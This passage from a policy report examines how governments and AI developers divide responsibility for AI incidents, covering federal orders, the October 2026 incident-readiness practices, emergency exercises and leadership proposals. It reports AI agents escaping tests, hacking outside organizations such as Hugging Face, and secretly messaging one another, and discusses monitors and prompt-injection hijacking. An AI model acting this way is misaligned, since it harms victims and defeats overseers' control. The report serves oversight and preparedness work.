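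The warning reached the top of the government quickly, but through personal contacts. Bessent could gather the bank executives because the Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector. Hospitals and water companies depend on other departments, and a Treasury secretary would not normally call them. CISA coordinates security guidance for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but it does not appear in Horizon's account of these meetings. Bessent has since reportedly pushed for faster action to protect infrastructure outside finance.

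In drafting its response, the government also bypassed some of the people who would manage an attack. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the work. The National Security Council's cyber staff were reportedly not central to it, although senior council officials can order agencies to form a unified coordination group under PPD-41, President Obama's cyber directive. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, reportedly delayed an earlier version. Wiles reportedly favored a voluntary approach, and Trump adopted one.

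### What Executive Order 14409 assigned

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, and NSPM-11, a companion memorandum on AI in national security, in the same month. The table lists the main jobs the executive order assigns, as Horizon describes them.

| Organization | Job under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, confirm them and decide which fixes to distribute first |
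| NSA | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| CISA | Orders civilian federal agencies to improve their defenses faster, and helps agencies, states, cities and infrastructure operators obtain security tools |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on nearly every step |
| NIST | Advises on the test of models' cyber abilities and on how developers share models |
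| Defense Department (now the Department of War) | Strengthens the defenses of its own systems |
| Office of Personnel Management | Hires more cybersecurity specialists for temporary federal posts |

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the development of a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a covered frontier model. Under a separate framework, developers can choose to give the government access to a model before release. CISA can then help infrastructure operators get access to some covered models to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

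The classified test determines whether a new ability threatens national security, which a company cannot determine alone. Because the results are classified, most of the people who would deal with the consequences cannot see them. A state emergency manager might learn that the NSA considers a model dangerous without learning what it can do. FEMA's liaison officers were in a similar position in the 1990s, when they had to turn confidential FBI reports into advice for relief planners.

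People in the industry disagree about giving this job to the NSA. The agency has some of the government's best technical staff and long experience with secrets, but OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to lead the evaluations. They supported a larger role for NIST's AI center, which already had voluntary testing agreements with the developers. The NSA mainly collects foreign communications, so a company may wonder whether the agency would want a newly found flaw fixed or would rather use it. The NSA can reply that it also protects military and classified networks, which often run the same software as everyone else's.

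The memorandum also told the NSA to help willing companies protect their models from theft and copying. It told the Office of Personnel Management to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of vetted outside experts the government can call on. The reserve is a little like the Energy Department's nuclear teams, which borrow scientists from the weapons laboratories. To be as useful in an emergency as those teams, its members would have to train with the agencies they would help.

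Both documents mainly divide the work that comes before an attack. Neither names the FBI, which leads the investigation of cyberattacks and would receive many of the companies' calls. Horizon's list of agencies likely to matter for AI security includes neither FEMA nor CDC. That omission is understandable because the order was a reaction to a model with unusual hacking skills, and PPD-41 already covers cyberattacks. Horizon notes that if AI advances as quickly in biology, a different set of offices will become important. Those offices would have to learn about the models during the emergency unless someone included them earlier.

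The Commerce Department took the most forceful federal action in this period, though it had no role in either document. Soon after Trump signed the documents, it restricted foreign access to a particular frontier model, with support from its export control bureau. Commerce had previously used such controls mainly on chips and chipmaking machines. An export control can limit who uses a model, but it would not stop an agent that has escaped inside the United States.

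### The task force and CISA

By the beginning of November the White House also had an AI task force, which promised to ensure that the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had been absent from public discussions of the group. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

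Their concern follows from the executive order, which made CISA responsible for getting security tools to those operators. If the task force sets priorities without CISA, the agency will receive decisions without the reasoning behind them, and the task force will not hear from the people who know what a small utility can manage. For example, a water company with one computer technician needs more than government-provided access to a powerful AI model to search for flaws with it.

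The case for leaving CISA out is that a small group can decide faster and its members need enough authority to commit their departments. Earlier in the year CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year, while the Treasury had a secretary with direct access to the President. But CISA still has to carry out much of the work, so its weakness is also a reason for the task force to find out what it can do. In October the agency was still capable enough to help write the government's most detailed advice on escaped AI agents.

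### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Over the summer, several companies' models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations. The document describes ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It calls AI "super intelligence," the term the government now prefers, and NIST's center and the NSA's AI Security Center have changed their names to match.

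Two definitions matter most for deciding when to raise an alarm.

- A control incident, like the attack on Hugging Face, involves significant uninstructed actions by an agent that break its operator's limits. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

If staff find an open route to the internet on a test machine before any agent has used it, that would be a near-miss. If an agent uses the route to leave the test without permission, that is likely to be a control incident. By this definition, OpenAI arguably had a control incident in late May 2026, when its agents first got online. The state reporting laws have a much higher threshold.

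The NSA's announcement describes control incidents more narrowly than the joint document does, as involving actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). Agents that secretly pass messages on a company's internal server might meet the joint document's description but not the announcement's. A company that read only the announcement might therefore miss the early warnings that the practices were meant to catch.

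The word "uninstructed" also excludes some events. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not mainly a control incident. The distinction helps later, when investigators want to know whether to fix the model or find a criminal. In the first hours, nobody may know whether the agent was hijacked, and the victim needs the same warning in both cases.

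The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in the Hugging Face attack. But an agent could also move machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without permission and without hacking anything. PPD-41 would not clearly apply to such incidents, so the first agency to learn of unauthorized payments might have no duty to tell the others.

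The ten practices fall into five stages, which affect different parts of a handoff.

| Stage | Practices | Part of the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls; 2. Prepare the organization and its staff | Control |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors | Notice inside the company |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence; 6. Shut down the activity | Evidence and control |
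| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Control |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Notice and information |

Nothing in the table concerns lead responsibility, since the document advises companies and cannot decide which agency takes charge.

The technical advice assumes that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems around them. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, limit its connections to an approved list, and run each test on a machine that they then discard. They should also restrict communication between agents and be able to cut agents off quickly. A written policy, enforced automatically, should set out in advance how to respond to particular situations. Such a policy might have helped OpenAI's on-call responders in June.

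Some of the organizational advice would make it easier for outsiders to help, such as the recommendation that companies create a channel for reporting incidents that seem to involve their agents. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI lab after the July attack, and with such channels it could have sent each lab the same technical evidence and asked whether it matched a current test. The channels would work only if the people reading the messages could find out what their company's agents were doing.

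The agencies also want senior executives to be briefed on the risks and take part in decisions to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Executives can accept a delay when an engineer may not feel able to. But they know less about the details, so this approach depends on someone bringing them the right facts, which did not happen before OpenAI's restart in July.

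The practices warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the amount of data involved. People cannot read everything a thousand agents produce, but they can examine samples, test whether the monitors catch planted violations, and decide what a serious alert means. Experts told Johnson that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring works best.

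Developers should also work with independent auditors. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on METR, Redwood Research and a few other little-known organizations, and ask why they do not use established security firms. The criticism is fair for questions about how an intruder moved through a network, which security firms investigate every week, but weaker for questions about why an AI agent acted as it did. Researchers from METR and Redwood, for example, worked out the motive of OpenAI's agents by reading the agents' reasoning. A company can also use both kinds of reviewer.

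### Telling the government

Practice 9, which asks companies to notify the government, is the closest federal counterpart to the state reporting laws for these incidents, but ignoring it breaks no federal rule. The practices about warning affected parties and the government come at the end of the list, after the advice on restarting work. The agencies say that companies should consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so a company does not have to finish its repairs before notifying anyone. Still, an engineer reading the list from top to bottom could easily mistake it for a sequence.

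It matters which agency receives a notice because each can do different things with it. NIST's center can study the model but does not run emergency operations. The NSA can compare the activity with what it knows of foreign attackers. CISA and the FBI have their usual roles in a cyberattack, although the FBI is not one of the three agencies that wrote the document. A company could call both instead of relying on one to tell the other.

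Near-misses call for a slower process than emergencies because nobody needs rescuing. They belong in information sharing, which NIST's workshop slides describe as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society that helps all of them prevent incidents. Sending every near-miss to an emergency desk could also overwhelm it. Johnson reported that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer.

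An office receiving so many notices would have to decide which were urgent, but the government has no common scale for that yet. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set their own severity scores and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Without a common scale, two companies could score the same event differently, and the one with the stricter scale would look less safe because it reported more.

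### The cryptography findings as a test

The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found late in 2026 tested these arrangements within weeks and fit neither of them. Researchers had asked the models to look for weaknesses, so there was no control incident and the October practices did not apply. The Treasury's clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, which a manufacturer can usually fix with an update. Replacing a cryptographic method takes longer because everyone who uses it has to change systems that must still work together.

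The public also had to follow two sets of findings. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. NIST announced on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. Federal agencies had warned on December 2 about different weaknesses, the details of which remained secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency explained that the two were separate, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

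The companies' private notice to the government seems to have worked, but conflicting public notices followed on December 2 because no one in the government was clearly responsible for speaking on the subject. NIST sets the civilian standards, the NSA protects classified networks, and CISA advises everyone else.

The NSA went further in private, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of December 5, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

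The NSA's request has a reasonable basis. Every new weakness gives attackers another target while banks, hospitals and governments are still replacing the old methods, and a weakness known only to a small team is less likely to leak. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also supports careful disclosure, but she opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign group finds such a weakness during a pause, American defenders will know less about it than the attackers do.

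Coordination by the NSA raises a further difficulty because the agency describes its mission as combining foreign signals intelligence with cybersecurity. A secret weakness in cryptography is valuable for intelligence as long as other countries do not fix it. In its public notice, the agency called for a faster change to newer methods, which suggests that it put defense first on this occasion. But outsiders cannot check its choices if it decides who may discuss the findings, a power the FBI had over the anthrax results in 2001. A CISA or NIST official with a duty to the affected operators could sit on the small team and argue for telling them more.

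### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would move the lead on frontier AI toward the Commerce Department. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator there, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how early the government would become involved. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

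Approval before release would not, on its own, have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. An evaluator inside the company would have had a better chance, because if they had learned in June that agents were reaching the internet, they could have reported it without waiting for OpenAI's managers to decide whether it was serious. But the evaluator would need access to the company's security alerts as well as its model tests, and instructions about when to call CISA or the FBI. The regulator would probably have to hand over a live incident to those agencies, since it would not have their investigators or repair teams.

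The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for its costs. Liability gives a company a strong reason to contain its agents, but it can also lead lawyers to delay telling a victim who attacked it. Congress could reduce that risk by preventing prompt notices from being used against the companies that give them.

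None of the proposals is law, and the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the new Congress passed it in January, government evaluators might not arrive at the companies until the middle of 2028.

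## What exercises have tested, from TOPOFF 2000 to AI tabletop exercises

Practice 2 of the October 2026 federal guidance advises AI developers to rehearse handoffs. Emergency planners mainly use two kinds of rehearsal.

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a fictional emergency. The exercise takes a few hours, so senior officials are willing to attend. Organizers quickly learn whether two agencies both expect to lead, or whether nobody knows whom a company should call. But a participant who promises to send logs to the FBI does not have to find the logs, get a lawyer's approval or deal with a file that is too large to send.

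In a full-scale exercise, fire engines drive to the scene, laboratories handle samples, and officials telephone real duty desks. Organizers can time each step and see where it stalls. These exercises cost far more than tabletop exercises and take crews away from real emergencies, so agencies hold few of them.

### TOPOFF 2000 and TOPOFF 3

Congress directed the Justice Department to test how senior officials would manage terrorist attacks in several places at once. The department called the exercise TOPOFF, short for "top officials", and held it in May 2000.

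In the Denver exercise, local, state and federal officials and the staff of three hospitals learned that someone had secretly released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts center three days earlier. The organizers let the players' decisions shape the rest of the scenario. The outbreak grew to more than 2,000 cases of pneumonic plague, a lung infection that spreads from person to person, including hundreds of people who caught it from someone else.

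*A Plague on Your City* (Henderson, Inglesby and colleagues, 2001) described what went wrong in the Denver exercise. It was often unclear who was in charge. Decisions were slow because officials made them in conference calls with dozens of people. Medicine was scarce, and even with a simulated delivery from the national stockpile, officials had to decide who should get it first and how to distribute it. State health staff also had to build working relationships with federal agencies while the simulated epidemic was spreading.

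The simulated attack in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, involved a chemical weapon, and Coast Guard crews checked the remains of a vehicle for residue. According to American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism*, the federal government gave the city $983,000 for the exercise. Portsmouth arranged help in advance from more than 40 sources in New Hampshire, Maine and Massachusetts, promised to pay for overtime and supplies, and found cover for its fire department. The organizers did not tell Portsmouth exactly when the exercise would begin, but the neighboring towns knew that a call might come. Portsmouth could therefore learn how well the crews worked together, but not how many would have come without warning.

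In April 2005 DHS held TOPOFF 3, which Relias Media's *TOPOFF exercise includes chemicals, airborne plague* described as the largest counterterrorism exercise in American history. The scenario again used a chemical and plague, with a car bomb spreading a toxic chemical in Connecticut and pneumonic plague breaking out in New Jersey. The organizers wanted to see how agencies handled urgent intelligence and whether they coordinated their public statements.

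By the time of the TOPOFF 3 exercise in April 2005, President Bush's 2003 order and a new national response plan were supposed to have settled who was in charge. DHS's inspector general later found that officials at every level of government did not understand the plan. They were confused, for example, about the difference between the principal federal official and the federal coordinating officer. Four months after the exercise, those two roles came into conflict during Hurricane Katrina.

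### Who checks that agencies fix the faults

In its September 2001 report, GAO judged that federal counterterrorism exercises were improving but that agencies needed to evaluate them better. Justice Department inspectors found in 2010 that the FBI still did not consistently write down faults, which an agency must do before it can assign anyone to fix them.

After Katrina, Congress ordered FEMA to run a national exercise program and track the corrective actions that followed. In 2009, GAO found that officials had not systematically tracked whether agencies completed them. FEMA could not make other departments report to it, as was also the case with its plan for a nuclear explosion.

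This problem would be worse in joint exercises with AI companies. A President can order a department to fix a fault, but nobody can order a developer to fix one found in a voluntary drill unless a law or contract requires it.

### CISA's exercises of 2024

On June 13, 2024, CISA led the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how their organizations would share information about it.

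The FBI, NSA, Defense Department, ODNI and the military's Cyber National Mission Force took part, according to CyberScoop (2024). Participating companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the fictional incident at the time, although an agency official said it explored "threats we are seeing now".

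Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. Participants, who this time included critical infrastructure companies that use AI in their operations, tested a draft playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the two exercises were meant to explore how companies, agencies and foreign partners could share information, how companies respond to a multi-stage attack, and where participants' plans needed work.

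The *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook* came out in January 2025. CISA promised to update it regularly, but no revised edition appears to have followed. In September 2025, CISA's web page on the exercises still listed only two exercises and described the playbook as still to be written. There is also no public sign that anyone used the playbook during the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had taken part in the first exercise.

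The playbook might not have helped much. CISA's exercises dealt with cyber incidents involving an AI system. Their published objectives concern sharing information, and none covers stopping a developer's own agents or warning the company those agents are attacking. Still, playbooks are worth keeping up to date because they are cheap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements to AI security with help from more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Incident response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance.

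### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

Research organizations have run most of the published AI exercises since then. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, has been the most active. According to Richard Girven of RAND, its team had run 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine invented AI crises and players who included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In each two-hour session, the players usually act as senior officials advising the President, and the crisis takes a new turn after the first round.

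The scenario closest to the Hugging Face attack is called Robot Insurgency. In the first round, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second round, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

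The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. These responses were incompatible, but some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

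The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and said it had no detailed plan for doing so. The government would have to work with the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Private companies also had much of the expertise needed to study the agents.

Few, if any, of the participants came from those companies. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. RAND lists the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce, along with the intelligence community, as sources of participants. It does not list DHS or the Justice Department, although the intelligence community includes parts of both. So the sessions are good evidence of what presidential advisers would want to know, but weaker evidence of how the FBI,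 CISA and a developer would work together.

RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a national cabinet. The scenario had criminals using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, after the government had publicly backed the company that made it.

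Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that officials in the exercises lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They had no agreed threshold for deciding, and because they could not assess the model independently, they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer was awkward because it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong firm.

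In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. That removed whatever influence the government had, since blocking one company's users no longer stopped the attacks. An open-weight release also changes the handoff, because once criminals run a model on their own machines, no developer has the logs or can switch the model off, and investigators have to start from what the victims can see.

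Other exercises have focused on national strategy. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day event in spring 2025. The resulting report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately. In a simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players represented the CIA, the State Department and China, among others, and had to deal with conflicting priorities and institutional blind spots. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers a biological crisis that AI helped to cause. It proposes better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also have helped Denver's hospitals in TOPOFF 2000.

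*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for a political backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Curi reports that the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told her that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well hold technical drills that they do not discuss with reporters, but a plan for explaining a disaster to Congress does not help an on-call engineer decide whether to wake someone at the FBI.

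No published description of these exercises lists developers, AI testing institutes, the FBI or CISA, and emergency managers all playing their own roles. CISA's 2024 exercises came closest, because real companies participated alongside government agencies.

### How well a drill predicts the real thing

The TOPOFF exercises were fairly good at exposing weaknesses that later caused trouble. During the anthrax attacks, seventeen months after the Denver exercise, CDC complained of confusing lines of authority, and some health officials met their federal counterparts for the first time. The confusion over two federal roles in TOPOFF 3 returned within months, during Katrina. The RAND players' worry about attribution in 2025 was also borne out in July 2026, when about a week passed between Hugging Face's discovery of the attack and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

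However, these are a few memorable cases, and it is easy to pick out the faults that recurred and forget those that did not. Exercises also miss what their designers do not think of. Denver's players practiced for an epidemic that began in a theater, so the exercise could not have taught anyone that anthrax would leak from sealed mail. Colonial Pipeline had run exercises but still had no plan for a ransom demand. At the start of the second round, the RAND players were told who was behind the attack, so they never had to work it out, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their evidence to do so.

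A good performance in an exercise is weaker evidence than a bad one. Participants know that something is about to happen, and they do not risk money, lives or their jobs by making the wrong choice. An engineer will find it harder to stop a real test that has taken weeks to prepare than an imaginary one, especially when the alert may be false. But if people cannot agree on whom to call during an exercise, they are unlikely to do better in a real incident.

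Real incidents can be used to check exercise results. On July 28, 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Agents had acted without permission against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. OpenAI took about five and a half hours after its July 19 alert to begin stopping its test. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's incident involved far more agents, and AISI's figure excludes the time the agents were active before anyone noticed.

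### What an AI handoff drill should measure

"Response time" can mean several things, and a company could report the most flattering one. A drill should time each part of the handoff separately, using start and end points that everyone agrees on beforehand.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | A real case for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The agent or user first does something harmful or forbidden | Someone recognizes it as an incident | OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began |
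| Time to first correct call | Someone recognizes the incident | An organization that can act on the news has received it | CISA joined the Colonial Pipeline call about seven hours after discovery |
| Time to usable evidence | The first call | The receiver can warn others or trace the attacker | CISA still lacked technical details on Colonial's fourth day |
| Time to shutdown | The first alert | Staff have confirmed that every copy has stopped | OpenAI found and shut down another copy ten days after the July 19 alert |
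| Time to a named lead | The first call to the government | Everyone can name the person or group coordinating the response | Agencies formed a group three days after FireEye published its SolarWinds findings |

The organizers would have to decide in advance whom participants should call in each scenario. If a pipeline company is under attack, either the FBI or CISA might be correct. If a user seems to be growing dangerous bacteria, it would be the FBI. If an agent is loose in another company's network, the victim should also get a call. If the organizers cannot agree on the correct contact, they have already found a fault in the handoff process.

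If the drill scored only speed, a company could do well by reporting everything. The organizers should therefore include false alarms, such as a hacking test that looks dramatic but stays within its limits, and record how often staff call the authorities or stop work unnecessarily. They could then compare a fast company that is often wrong with a slower, more accurate one. Without false alarms, the drill would also be too easy, because staff would know that any alert was real.

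The people who would receive the alert should take part in the exercise, at a time they do not expect. OpenAI's on-call staff handled the June 27 warning, and OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Even a small company could start with a short exercise. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about the failure of a fictional AI system. To measure timings, however, staff need to actually make the calls and send the files. One simple test is to call the agency's duty desk, say that it is an exercise, and send a set of invented logs as large as those Hugging Face had to sort. This would show whether the agency can open them and pick out what matters.

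Each fault should have a named owner and a deadline, and the organizers should repeat the failed step after the deadline. A second call to the same desk might take ten minutes, so the fix would be far easier to check than the corrective actions from a national exercise. Developers and agencies could publish their times and the number of unresolved faults without revealing how their systems work. After a few rounds, outsiders could at least see whether the times were getting shorter.

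## Proposals for dividing the roles, tried on one scenario

A drill can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but someone still has to decide who should be responsible for responding. Since 2024, several research organizations have published proposals for assigning that responsibility, and China and the United Kingdom have their own arrangements. Most of the proposals include similar supporting measures, such as regular exercises and safe ways for employees to raise concerns. They differ mainly over who should lead once an AI system causes an incident.

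### Designs from research organizations

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the detecting, with little checking by outsiders.

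The RAND researchers propose that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They propose that governments agree with developers on what counts as loss of control, track computing resources and consider making incident reports mandatory. Shamir and colleagues reported that officials who took part in RAND's European exercises also wanted everyone to agree on escalation thresholds beforehand.

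*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would give more of the work to government. It argues that private companies have most of the technical expertise but lack the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage these risks for the country. It would make NIST's AI center the lead among federal agencies for AI risks and fund it properly. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group to coordinate the departments.

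The CNAS plan relies on existing arrangements for the response itself. CISA would update its incident playbooks with help from AI companies, and agencies would hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits. Egan and her colleagues also want a standing process for reviewing incidents, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding in real time. Their political argument is that a disaster could set back American AI for decades, as they believe Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

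The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a system for warnings that come before any incident. It divides the roles among finders, who discover a dangerous ability in a model; coordinators, who sort the reports; and defenders, who can act on them. The coordinator would be an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It would pass each report to a working group under the agency that knows the subject, such as CISA for hacking or the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

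FAS estimated that the office would need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. That budget would pay for careful reading and could also pay for a night desk, since staffing one seat around the clock takes about five full-time people. But FAS designed the office to sort reports rather than manage emergencies. FAS also wrote the plan when President Biden's AI order required developers to report dangerous abilities to the bureau. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

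*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed an AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers. It also proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, and inspectors stationed inside AI companies. The hotline would help in one of the paper's scenarios, in which employees at a developer fear that a new system threatens national security but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

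All these designs need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) examined how quickly the government could borrow them in a crisis and found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. One route excludes people from for-profit companies, which rules out AI developers' staff. The highest security clearances can take more than a year, and many AI experts in the United States cannot get them because they are not citizens. Company employees also often hold stock options, which they would be reluctant to give up for a few weeks of public service.

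LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national reserve corps of experts who have already passed security checks and train together, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. It also suggests keeping outside experts on call under contract. President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security ordered a similar reserve. A reserve does not settle who leads, so it could be combined with any of the other plans.

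### China and the United Kingdom

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards that need monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, which are prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, whereas American companies still have no common severity scale.

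Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to safeguards it will apply if its model crosses a dangerous threshold. These policies fit the first two phases. The researchers compare them to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes, so their proposal offers little guidance for the hours after an agent gets out. They acknowledge that China's existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and security problems, and less with catastrophes.

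The United Kingdom separates AI expertise from authority. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models with the developers' cooperation, but it is not a regulator. In an emergency, the type of harm determines which department leads, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, can decide unclear cases. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital, the health department would lead on patient care, the National Cyber Security Centre would help with the hospital's computers and the police would investigate. The institute could explain what the model could do, but could not order the developer to stop a test.

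*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. It recommends dividing responsibility according to how much control each organization actually has over the model and its applications, what information it can access and how well it can respond. That is a sensible rule, but in an emergency, control, information and the ability to respond often belong to different organizations.

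### Three models of leadership

The proposals and existing arrangements fall into three groups, although some of them borrow from more than one.

In the developer-led model, the company whose agent caused the incident runs the response and decides whom to notify. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 follow this model, as do most of RAND's recommendations for the early stages. The best argument for it is speed, because the developer can cut off an agent running on its own computers before any official has heard of the incident. The UK institute did something similar when its own test went wrong in July 2026, and contained the incident within about an hour.

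One drawback is that the victim depends on the developer, which it may sue. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The developer also knows little about how a victim works, so it may judge an incident minor when the victim would not.

In the joint model, several agencies lead together, as they do under PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents. FAS's working groups and Britain's lead departments also divide the work by subject. The advantage is that the agencies already have the powers and experience they need in an emergency. The FBI can obtain a search warrant, CISA can warn other organizations, and the Department of Health and Human Services has long dealt with hospitals.

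But nobody in a joint group can overrule the others, and forming the group takes time. The agencies needed three days to form one after FireEye published its findings on SolarWinds. A group can also leave out an organization it needs. Experts made this criticism to Geller about the White House task force, which does not include CISA.

Under the single-agency model, one AI agency receives the first call and directs the response. CNAS's plan for NIST's center is the closest of the detailed proposals, though it leaves much of the incident response to CISA. The emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues proposed, Apollo Research's reporting scheme and the Commerce Department regulator in the current bills are also steps toward this model. Developers would have one number to call, and the people answering would understand what an AI agent can do.

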